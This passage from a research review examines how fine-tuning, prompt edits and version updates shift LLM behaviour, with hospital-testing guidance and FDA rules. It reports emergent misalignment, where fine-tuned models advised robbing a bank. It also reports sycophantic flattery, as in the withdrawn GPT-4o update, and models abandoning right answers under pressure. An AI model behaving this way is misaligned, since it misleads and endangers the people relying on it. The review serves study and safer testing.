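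Both models are long out of date, but the same effect appears in later ones. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on the same two collections, after removing any questions about safety. They repeated each run with five random seeds and tested the models on 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning substantially increased the share of requests fulfilled in every case, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. After four passes through Dolly, Llama fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

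Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on the same questions with answers that Llama itself had written. This repeated the training procedure but gave the model almost nothing new to learn. Refusals weakened far less than with the original answers, and after one pass through the Dolly questions the model was slightly safer than before. The loss of refusals therefore seems to come mostly from the new content rather than the training procedure.

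A count of fulfilled requests can exaggerate the harm, because a model may technically fulfil a request with harmless text. Fraser and colleagues therefore measured the toxicity of responses to requests for hate speech. Fine-tuning on Dolly raised the average and maximum toxicity of Mistral's responses. The average for Llama changed much less, although Llama fulfilled more requests.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) found that even fine-tuning on school mathematics made Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B substantially less safe, though training on harmful material did more damage. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the increase in unsafe answers levelled off after fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples. These later results come from small models, so they don't show how much safety a large current model would lose.

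### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on faulty answers in one field can change its behaviour in unrelated fields, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when models they had trained to write code with security flaws gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material. The result for teaching material suggests that the change depends on the context in which the model learns the flaws, not only on the flaws themselves.

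Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment to bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and personal finance, and used GPT-4o to write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, while training on the correct answers did not. For example, after training on bad advice about car maintenance, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

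Fine-tuning on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than fine-tuning on obviously wrong ones. This is a concern for hospitals and law firms because subtle mistakes in their training data are more likely to be overlooked. But text written by people had a weaker effect than the artificial datasets. It caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Experiments with thousands of deliberately wrong answers may therefore overstate the risk of fine-tuning on an ordinary archive that contains some errors.

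The effect varies greatly between models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), training on insecure code lowered alignment scores by 3.74 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 2.38 for GPT-4o. Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b improved by 0.97 points. Larger models tended to lose more, with a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models, but the correlation depends on a few very large models that also differ from the others in design and earlier training. A larger model also did worse within a single family. In an experiment on medical data cited in the paper, about 42% of Qwen3-32B's answers were misaligned, compared with 0% to 9% for the 8-billion-parameter version.

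The field a model is fine-tuned on seems to matter less than which model it is. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three fine-tuned models on 168 prompts from outside their training fields, with eight answers to each. The misalignment rate was 26.8% after medical training, 34.5% after financial training and 27.3% after sports training.

### How researchers judge misalignment

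These percentages depend heavily on the grading. Usually, a second language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives the standard rule, which counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. This cut-off can make a gradual change look sudden. If every answer's alignment score fell from 35 to 25, the misalignment rate would jump from 0% to 100%. A fall from 90 to 35 would leave the rate at 0%.

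Automatic graders often agree with people. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash matched human judgments in 88% to 96% of comparisons, depending on the task. But this agreement doesn't establish what should count as misaligned. Wang and colleagues used a stricter definition, counting an answer only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. A wish for more power alone didn't count. They also read a sample of each model's high-scoring answers before calling the model misaligned.

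A more serious objection is that harmless training can produce similar rates of misalignment. *Position* (2026), a critique of this research, reports on two models trained on harmless preferences, one about aesthetic taste and the other about toilet humour. Under the usual rule, the aesthetic model gave 54 misaligned answers out of 918 coherent ones (5.9%), and the toilet-humour model gave 47 out of 1,039 (4.5%). Another group had found 4.0% after training on deliberately insecure code. Each model in the critique gave 1,200 answers, of which 282 and 161 respectively were too incoherent to count, so some of the apparent misalignment could be a general loss of quality. To separate misalignment from quality loss, a study needs a control trained on harmless data. It also needs more than the usual eight questions, because hundreds of answers to the same eight questions are far from independent.

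Differences in answer length can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. Only 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and further risky training didn't misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model a second time, so its apparent resistance had come from the data format. They reproduced the original effect but consider the evidence for it less robust than earlier work claimed.

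Rao and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned model on a standard set of harmful requests and saw no strong sign of misalignment, even though it gave harmful answers to harmless questions. A hospital that checked only whether the model refused harmful requests would have missed the change. Even a test with open questions should report different kinds of behaviour separately. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares original and fine-tuned models on eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and finds that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in different ways.

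### Friendlier models and undue agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) produced sycophancy, which is undue agreement with the user, by changing only the style of the training answers. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, they rewrote the model's side of 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer, then fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models on the rewritten conversations.

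On four sets of questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 12.1 when the user also expressed emotion. A test with neutrally worded questions would have shown some of this increase in errors, but not how much larger it became when a distressed user stated a false belief.

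The usual checks found almost no change. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before and scored about the same on two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The exception was Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on one of the tests. As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. Errors rose by at most 3 points and sometimes fell by as much as 13, so fine-tuning in general wasn't the cause. A system prompt asking for warmth also increased errors, though less consistently than fine-tuning.

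OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update to the public on April 25, 2025, and decided within two days that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. The company changed the system prompt late on April 27 as a first remedy and began restoring the previous version the next day.

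The update had generally done well on OpenAI's fixed question sets, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and a small number of trial users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. Its safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and none of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work wasn't yet part of the release process.

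User approval was also a poor check on this update. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes can favour agreeable answers. The trial judged the result by the same kind of ratings, so the fault introduced in training could easily have raised the update's score. OpenAI also thinks the problem may have come from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. After withdrawing the update, it began adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

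### Resisting pressure and accepting evidence

A test that only counts how often a model changes its answer after an objection can give a good score to a model that keeps its answer even when it should change it. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how often the model changes its answer in two cases. After the model has answered a question, the user either suggests a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure, or supplies a note with evidence for the right answer.

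unsupported yielding = right answers abandoned under pressure / answers that were right at first

rational updating = wrong answers corrected on evidence / answers that were wrong at first

The first rate corresponds to 100% minus retention and the second to acquisition, except that here a user's message takes the place of the configuration change. A good model has a low first rate and a high second rate.

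Ma, Zou and colleagues tested four small open models on four sets of questions. They then trained each model on pairs of better and worse responses to keep its right answers under pressure. The first two columns of figures are averages from before this training.

| Model | Yielding (%) | Updating (%) | Sets where training reduced yielding | Of these, sets where updating got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
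| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5 | 60.7 | 4 of 4 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6 | 64.1 | 4 of 4 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9 | 59.8 | 4 of 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1 | 53.7 | 0 of 4 | – |

Training a model to yield less could severely damage its updating. On a set of factual claims, Llama 3.1 8B's yielding fell by 32.9 points, but its updating fell by 53.7. On a set of questions about lesser-known people and things, the same training reduced its yielding by 41.9 points and improved its updating by 9.6, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Qwen3, which had resisted pressure best before training, yielded more often on all four sets afterwards.

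The last column needs some caution because it includes any set on which updating fell with either form of evidence, a reference note or the user's own claim. Some falls were small enough to be chance, such as 1.2 points for Llama 3.2 3B on one measure. Training also changes which questions a model gets right at first, so the rates before and after cover slightly different questions. A tester can avoid this by comparing only the questions that both versions initially got right, or only those that both initially got wrong. Neither problem could easily explain a drop of more than 50 points.

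Training for both goals at once reduced the conflict, but in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, the two rates still did not both improve. The source of the evidence also mattered. Before any training, the models corrected 7 to 15 percentage points fewer of their wrong answers when the same note appeared as the user's own opinion.

For the triage assistant, this means testing two cases. If a nurse insists that a patient can wait but offers no new evidence, the assistant should keep its answer. If the nurse reports a new and alarming blood pressure reading, it should change its answer. Ma, Zou and colleagues did not test false evidence, which real users also supply, so a model could do well on both of their measures and still accept a misread blood pressure.

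## Why do models react differently, and can the losses be predicted?

Most experiments so far measured what a change did to a model without testing why. Researchers have proposed six explanations for the differences between models. Experiments have directly tested two of them: that output formats interfere with reasoning, and that a small shift can change an answer the model only slightly prefers. The other four rest on comparisons between models or on suggestions in papers' discussion sections.

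### Explanations without a direct test

Models may react differently to a prompt because each developer lays out its training instructions in its own way. If so, a model should do best with prompts written by models from its own family. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), which has models write instructions for sets of tasks, found that GPT-4o's score rose by 3.5% with its own instructions, 4.6% with those of Mistral Large 2 and 5.6% with those of Gemini 2.0 Pro. This doesn't rule out an effect of layout, because the instructions may also have recommended different strategies. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks in different layouts, then test each copy on both layouts.

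Weaker models may have more room to improve. With instructions written by GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 gained 7.9% in its 8-billion-parameter version, 5.3% at 70 billion and 4.0% at 405 billion. The two weaker models in the cervical screening test also gained more than GPT-5.3. But limited room to improve can only explain a smaller gain, not a loss like GPT-5-Thinking's in the radiology test. Weaker models also don't always gain more. In Myles and colleagues' test of optimised prompts, the strongest model, GPT-5, gained most and the two smallest gained nothing.

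Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, so a step-by-step prompt may ask for something they already do. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025), which compares GPT-4o with GPT-5, suggests in its discussion that added structure can interfere with what a stronger model has learned. It supports this with an analogy to human experts who do worse when made to follow explicit rules. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) summarises earlier research in which reasoning models often did as well or better with simple prompts, while other models still gained from structured ones.

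But even reasoning models don't all follow this pattern. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that step-by-step prompts helped GPT-5-Thinking on a planning task but hurt GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5-mini became much more likely to offer no solution or ask for clarification. Some models let the user switch reasoning on and off, so a tester could add the same instruction in both modes and see whether it hurts performance only when reasoning is on.

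Fine-tuning may cause losses when the training data conflict with what a model has already learned. Ricci and colleagues propose this for image classifiers, in which newly added categories can interfere with old ones. For language models, *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) suggests nearly the reverse, that losses may come from too much training on material the model already handles well. Neither paper isolates the cause. Conflict does not easily explain the losses in Agha and Anwar's configuration B, which lost many of its parent's right answers after training mostly on the parent's own correct responses. A direct test would train one copy of a model on examples that match its existing answers and another on examples that contradict them, then compare the losses.

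### Do output formats get in the way of reasoning?

A fixed format can interfere in several ways. The model has to follow the format as well as do the task. Software may also enforce the format through constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break it. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that small models need to write down intermediate steps, and that a rigid format forces these steps into fields designed for software. The format may also lengthen the response until it reaches a length limit.

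In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it through constrained decoding. They gave six open models problems in mathematics, science and logic, and compared free-form answers with answers in four formats, each with and without constrained decoding. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a significant effect, and in 36 of those the request alone was enough. The request lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and constrained decoding accounted for 1.6 points.

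Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, improved by 1.2 to 2.5 points on average when prompted to use a specific format. But GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on the mathematics problems when software forced it to answer in XML.

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested a prompt that demanded a detailed form in JSON, a common machine-readable format, and added a control prompt that asked for the same content in ordinary prose. The table shows average accuracy over three runs on 100 hard mathematics problems.

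| Model | Simple step-by-step prompt (%) | Detailed prose (%) | Detailed JSON (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

The longer prompt explains only part of the loss. Haiku lost another 28 points of accuracy and GPT-4o-mini another 19 when they had to answer in JSON. Haiku's loss came largely from responses that were cut off at the length limit, which probably explains why Lee and colleagues found no such loss in the same model. GPT-4o-mini's loss persisted even when the limit was four times as high and no responses were cut off. It recovered 87% of the lost accuracy when it could reason freely first and fill in the JSON afterwards.

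Fan concludes that formats harm models with little spare capacity. But Sonnet and Haiku were equally accurate with the simple prompt, so accuracy can't measure that capacity. The explanation is hard to test without some other measure. Fan also cites an earlier causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

The cause of the losses may differ between models. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, asking three open models for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, but enforcing the format caused most of the loss. Enforcement lowered accuracy by 25.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B but only 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B.

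These experiments show that formats can harm reasoning, but they don't fully explain the radiology results. Lee and colleagues found that hidden reasoning before the answer also recovers most of the lost accuracy. GPT-5-Thinking reasons this way, so its 23-point fall probably had another cause, such as the preset list of answers or the way answers were marked. The list could also have helped Gemini by ruling out vague answers.

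### Answers with a small margin

Suppose the triage assistant is shown a real emergency and assigns a probability of 0.52 to "emergency" and 0.48 to "can wait". Under greedy decoding, it always answers "emergency". If a new prompt shifts 0.04 from "emergency" to "can wait", the probabilities become 0.48 and 0.52, and the assistant always answers "can wait".

The decision margin is the gap between the logit of the right answer and that of its strongest rival:

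margin = z(right answer) − highest z among the other answers

With two options, the margin is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, here ln(0.52 / 0.48) = 0.08. A shift of 0.16 reverses the answer. If the assistant had started at 0.95 and 0.05, its margin would have been 2.94, and the same shift would have lowered the 0.95 only to 0.94.

Under this account, even a trivial edit produces both lost and gained items because wrong answers with a small margin can change too. Two models lose different items because they are close to a tie on different questions. A large net change also requires a shift that favours right or wrong answers across many questions.

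The clearest support for this account is Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's batching experiment, in which every token that changed had been nearly tied with an alternative. If the account also holds for new model versions, the answers a model loses should mostly be ones it was unsure of. If models lost confident answers just as often, that would count against the account. Ricci and colleagues note that image classifiers sometimes lose confident answers, for example when those answers relied on misleading patterns in the data.

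### Predicting which answers a new version will lose

Sheng and Lu tested this on five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B v0.2 to v0.3, and Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2. They used greedy decoding and six tests, two each for multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

Seven signals that could warn of a loss were compared. Three come from a single model: its confidence in its answer, the margin between its top two options, and how widely it spreads its attention over the text. The other four compare the old and new versions. One of these, likelihood drift, measures how much more probable the new model's response is under the new model than under the old one. The other three measure differences in the probabilities of answer options, the probabilities of individual tokens, and the models' internal states.

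Sheng and Lu scored each signal by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen lost answer as riskier than a randomly chosen kept one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score below 0.5 means the model lost its more confident answers more often. Each cell gives the range across the five updates. The last column shows how the new model's score changed when they added likelihood drift, which they didn't use for multiple choice.

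| Test | Right answers lost (%) | Old model's confidence | New model's confidence | Adding likelihood drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, multiple choice | 25–29 | 0.74–0.84 | 0.82–0.85 | – |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 29–47 | 0.65–0.75 | 0.65–0.74 | – |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 3–24 | 0.54–0.68 | 0.62–0.78 | −0.07 to +0.04 |
| MATH, harder mathematics | 5–55 | 0.55–0.70 | 0.57–0.68 | −0.01 to +0.08 |
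| HumanEval, programming | 10–25 | 0.44–0.64 | 0.42–0.80 | −0.11 to +0.22 |
| MBPP, programming | 10–14 | 0.48–0.70 | 0.62–0.79 | −0.02 to +0.10 |

A new version could lose many of the old version's right answers even when the average score improved. Gemma 2 scored 14.2 points higher than Gemma 1.1 on MMLU-Pro but missed a quarter of the questions Gemma 1.1 had got right. Mistral v0.3 improved by 1.8 points on MATH but missed 55% of the questions the old version had got right. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. On GPQA, the old models got only 28% to 33% of the questions right, and guessing would give 25%.

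The old model's confidence predicted losses fairly well on multiple choice, and its margin did about equally well, which supports the margin account. The link was much weaker on mathematics and programming. Sheng and Lu hypothesize that this is because a multiple-choice answer depends on a single decision, whereas a long answer can be fluent and confident but still wrong. In a sixth update, from Llama 2 to the far stronger Llama 3, the relationship reversed on MMLU-Pro, with an AUROC of 0.30, though Llama 2 had few right answers to lose.

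No signal was best on every task. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple choice and was usually sufficient on GSM8K. Likelihood drift and the token comparison added the most on programming and MATH, but not for every update. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single one. The HumanEval figures are especially uncertain because each update lost only 10 to 17 answers.

These scores also require the tester to know which questions the old model got right. A hospital doesn't know this for new patient messages. When Sheng and Lu tested without this knowledge, the AUROC of the new model's confidence on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63, because a model also has low confidence on questions that both versions get wrong.

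Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This recovers some lost answers but gives up some of the new model's gains. For the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, choosing the questions by the new model's confidence caught 40% of the lost answers. Choosing them by the token comparison caught 27% and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. In the best of three cases, the method raised Gemma 2's accuracy on HumanEval by 1.8 points, or three questions, but Sheng and Lu had chosen the signal after seeing the results.

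The study doesn't cover changes of prompt, and its signals require access to a model's internals, which vendors of closed models don't provide.

### Training methods that reduce losses

Developers can also try to prevent losses during training. One method is distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model's probabilities. For language models whose base had changed, Echterhoff and colleagues trained a new adapter for the task in the usual way, then used distillation to train it further, with the old and new versions of the model as teachers. The adapter learned from the new version where it already predicted the right next token, and from the old version otherwise.

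The table compares the ordinary update with the result of this extra training. Lost items are a share of all items.

| Update | Test | Lost items (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 → Llama 2 | HellaSwag, choosing how a text continues | 10.3 → 6.1 | 72.9 → 79.5 |
| Llama 1 → Llama 2 | GSM8K | 8.5 → 7.6 | 33.1 → 36.7 |
| Phi 1.5 → Phi 2 | HellaSwag | 3.1 → 3.3 | 78.0 → 77.9 |
| Phi 1 → Phi 1.5 | GSM8K | 2.0 → 2.0 | 30.0 → 27.0 |

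Higher accuracy explains only part of the improvement in the first row, because Yan and colleagues' relative rate, which adjusts for accuracy, also fell, from 52% to 41%. The method worked best when the two versions were about equally accurate. Imitating a very weak old model, such as Phi 1, which scored 3% on GSM8K, lowered accuracy. The method also requires a second round of training with both versions for each task. Echterhoff and colleagues didn't test it on versions that split text into tokens differently, and they warn that the new model could inherit the old one's biases. All these models are now long out of date.

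Zhu and colleagues used a more selective method when training Mistral 7B on human preferences. They penalized departures from the starting model only on examples where the model being trained did worse. A lost item here is a response that a judge rates below the starting model's. The share of such responses fell in all 22 comparisons, across four datasets, two training methods and up to three automatic judges. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, it fell from 39.9% to 31.9% on one dataset and from 32.2% to 28.3% on another. On the second dataset, however, the share of responses preferred to the starting model's also fell, from 50.0% to 44.1%.

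Methods that directly preserve margins have so far shown results only for image classifiers. Ricci and colleagues train a classifier to learn new categories. During training they add a fixed bonus to the logits of the new categories, so the model has to recognise the old ones by a wider margin to compensate. They remove the bonus when the model goes into use. Because a large bonus makes the model worse at the new categories, they also distil from both the old model and a separately trained new one, which requires training another model. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, lost items fell from 9.2% to 6.1% with almost no change in overall error. The method may not carry over to language models, because they rarely gain a fixed set of new answer categories.

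Sometimes a developer can add a behaviour without retraining the model. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, wanted a small model that answers questions about images to choose "none of the above" when no option was right. Further training raised its rate of correct refusals from 55% to 87%, but on 5,626 answerable questions the model lost 140 right answers and gained only 33. Zhang instead left the model unchanged and added a small classifier that could veto its answers, setting the threshold on separate questions so that no right answer was lost. The veto also lost no right answers on the 5,626 questions, but it raised the rate of correct refusals only to 62%. A looser threshold raised the rate to 74% and lost eight right answers. A veto can only replace an answer with a refusal, so it can't correct the model's mistakes on answerable questions.

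## What should be tested before a changed model goes into use?

No warning signal or training method reliably prevents losses, so an organisation has to test a changed configuration before relying on it. A team that sets its limits after seeing the results can make almost any change pass. McKinney and colleagues recommend writing the objective, the measures and any pass mark into a protocol beforehand.

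### The procedure, step by step

Suppose the hospital has written another prompt for its triage assistant and wants to know whether to adopt it.

1. Freeze and record both configurations, including the model version, the full prompt, the settings, the length limit and the scoring program. The record should also say how the software delivers the prompt. When Yang and colleagues moved Llama 3 8B's instructions from the system message into the user's message, the number of unreadable first attempts rose from 12 to 55 out of 700.
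2. Choose items that nobody has used to write the prompt or train the model. McKinney and colleagues suggest taking consecutive real cases, which bring in the unclear ones. They also warn against information that only became available later. A record that already shows an antibiotic order gives away the answer in a test of whether a model recognises sepsis.
3. Run the old configuration twice, to find out how many results change without any edit.
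4. Run the new configuration at least as often, over the same days. Yang and colleagues ran Mistral 7B three times on 70 admission notes. In each run, it failed to produce a readable answer for 13 to 15 notes, but 17 different notes failed at least once.
5. Audit the scoring. People who don't know which version wrote an answer should mark a sample from both, including items whose marks didn't change. Unreadable answers need their own count. Yang and colleagues eliminated them by having software enforce the format.
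6. Classify the errors by type and severity, and have clinicians read every new critical error. The protocol should name the patient groups to examine separately, such as age groups.
7. Test behaviour outside the task. For the triage assistant, this includes requests it should refuse, similar requests it should fulfil, and nurses who object with and without new evidence.
8. Apply the limits in the protocol. If the new prompt fails, the team can revise it, but the next test needs fresh items because the team has now seen the results on these.
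9. Keep a way back. The hospital should store the old prompt together with the model version it was written for, check how long the vendor will offer that version, and decide who may order a return to it. Before the switch, the new configuration can read live messages for a while without showing its labels to the nurses.

### How many items are enough?

The test needs enough items to detect the smallest change that would matter. Write ψ for the expected turnover and δ for the net change, both as fractions. For McNemar's test, the number of items is approximately

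n = (1.96 × √ψ + 0.84 × √(ψ − δ²))² / δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means that the test would detect a real change of size δ four times out of five. With 15% turnover and a net change of 2 points,

n = (1.96 × √0.15 + 0.84 × √(0.15 − 0.0004))² / 0.0004

or about 2,940 items. The table gives the number for other cases.

| Turnover | 2-point change | 3-point change | 5-point change |
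|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 980 | 430 | 155 |
| 15% | 2,940 | 1,310 | 470 |
| 30% | 5,880 | 2,610 | 940 |

The number of test items needed grows in proportion to turnover, because every changed item adds noise to the net change. A team that doesn't know its turnover can estimate it by first running both configurations on a few hundred items.

Clinical studies are usually much smaller. The 31 tumour-board studies that Konzmann and colleagues reviewed covered 3,845 patients, an average of 124 per study. Most compared a model with a tumour board, not an old version of a model with a new one. If 15% of results changed between versions, a before-and-after test on 124 patients would have 80% power to detect a net change only if it were about 10 percentage points or more. With 25 cases, as in the specialists' review of the plain-language cancer reports, about four results would change, too few for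 McNemar's test to reach significance.

McKinney and colleagues point out that the number of available cases, time, money and the need for human reviewers often limit a study's size. A team that can't test enough cases can still look for large changes and read the individual errors.

### A limit on acceptable losses

A hospital that edits a prompt to get shorter answers needs to show only that the assistant's accuracy hasn't fallen by more than the hospital can accept. The largest acceptable loss is called the non-inferiority margin. If the margin is 2 percentage points, the new version passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the net change in accuracy lies above −2. Unlike an equivalence test, this test sets no limit on improvement.

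Suppose the hospital tests 1,000 messages and 150 results change, 75 in each direction. The net change is zero. Its standard error is √(0.15 / 1,000), or 1.2 points, so the confidence interval runs from −2.4 to +2.4 and the new prompt fails. To have an 80% chance of passing when the two versions are equally accurate, the hospital needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ψ / margin²

With 15% turnover and a 2-point margin, this again gives 2,940 items. A small test therefore makes it harder for a change to pass, whereas a rule that accepts any change without a significant loss would make passing easiest on the smallest tests.

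The margin should depend on how much harm an error can do, so missed emergencies and false alarms need separate margins. For a 5-point margin on missed emergencies, again with 15% turnover, the hospital would need about 470 emergencies. Only 5% of its messages are emergencies, so a random sample would need about 9,400 messages. Taking extra emergencies from the archive and reporting the two error rates separately would require less work. Overall accuracy on that set would not reflect accuracy on an ordinary day, because emergencies would be overrepresented.

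Small losses can also accumulate. If five successive edits each lower the assistant's score by 1.5 points, and each passes a comparison with the version before it, the assistant ends up 7.5 points worse. The hospital can prevent this by also comparing every new version with the one it originally approved.

### A separate limit for rare critical errors

Limiting how far accuracy may drop gives almost no protection against rare dangerous mistakes. If the rate of critical errors rose from 0.1% to 1%, accuracy might fall by less than a point, and the change could pass a test that allows a 2-point drop.

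Finding no critical errors in a small test isn't reassuring. If 3% of a model's answers contained one, the chance of seeing none in 100 cases would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean result in 100 cases is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 3%, which would mean about three critical errors a day for an assistant that reads 100 messages a day.

After n cases without a critical error, the highest plausible rate of such errors is about 3 / n. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 clean cases, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If one critical error turns up, it takes about 470 cases in total to show that the rate is below 1%. Repeated runs of the same case don't count toward these totals.

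Most hospitals can't have clinicians read 3,000 answers before every change, but they can add test cases designed to provoke the most dangerous mistakes, such as a patient describing a heart attack as indigestion. Those cases show whether the model makes a particular mistake but not how often real patients would encounter it. To estimate that rate, the hospital has to keep reviewing a sample of real messages after the switch.

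### A harmful prompt edit in a live product

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes what can go wrong even when the tester has ample resources. Anthropic added two sentences to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, to make the new model Claude Opus 4.7 less wordy. They limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail, and limited the text between tool calls (the points where the model uses another program) to 25 words. Anthropic found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal tests, so it released the edit with the model on April 16, 2026.

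Anthropic discovered the harm while investigating complaints that had begun in early March, before the edit existed. Two earlier changes had also made the product worse. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, and on March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline.

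During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each with a broader set of tests than before. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic restored the earlier prompt on April 20, four days after the release.

The evidence for the size of the harm is weak. Anthropic doesn't report how many tests it ran, how many questions the decisive test contained or how much its score varied between identical runs. With enough tests, one would show a 3% drop by chance. The same drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation, although both results came from the same test. If 3% means 3 points and turnover was 15%, detecting the drop reliably would have taken about 1,310 questions.

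Anthropic also says the sentences caused the damage in combination with other prompt changes. Testing each edit separately against the old prompt could miss such an interaction, so the final test has to cover the complete prompt that users will get. The edit also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, although it was meant to correct a tendency in Opus 4.7.

The reasoning bug got past automated tests, code reviews and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated changes, one of them an internal experiment, made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version. It has also promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every edit to Claude Code's system prompt, and to release riskier changes gradually. Claude Code writes software, so the size of its loss can't be used to predict the loss in a medical product, but a hospital could easily make the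 same testing mistakes.

### What regulators and journals require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A manufacturer must generally apply to the agency again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA can also authorise specific future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which reduces the need for new applications.

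The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan have three parts:

- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for developing and testing it, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

The test data should be independent of the training and tuning data and should generally come from other sites. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), a manufacturer that makes a listed change exactly as the protocol describes only has to document it. Any other change falls under the FDA's ordinary rules, which usually require a new submission.

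The guidance lists three kinds of change that such a plan could cover: retraining to improve performance, new sources or types of input, and use in a particular group of patients. Prompt edits aren't on the list, but it isn't exhaustive, so a manufacturer could presumably propose them if it described them specifically enough to test.

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, counts prompts among the parts through which a device may change over time, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The options for handling changes range from a note in the manufacturer's own records to FDA authorisation before the change.

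*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, quotes two passages that suit paired testing. The FDA would evaluate the finished device "as configured", not the underlying model alone, and a modified device could undergo the same tests as the original. The proposed tests include repeated runs, reworded inputs and attempts to make the device act outside its purpose, where refusing too much also counts as a failure.

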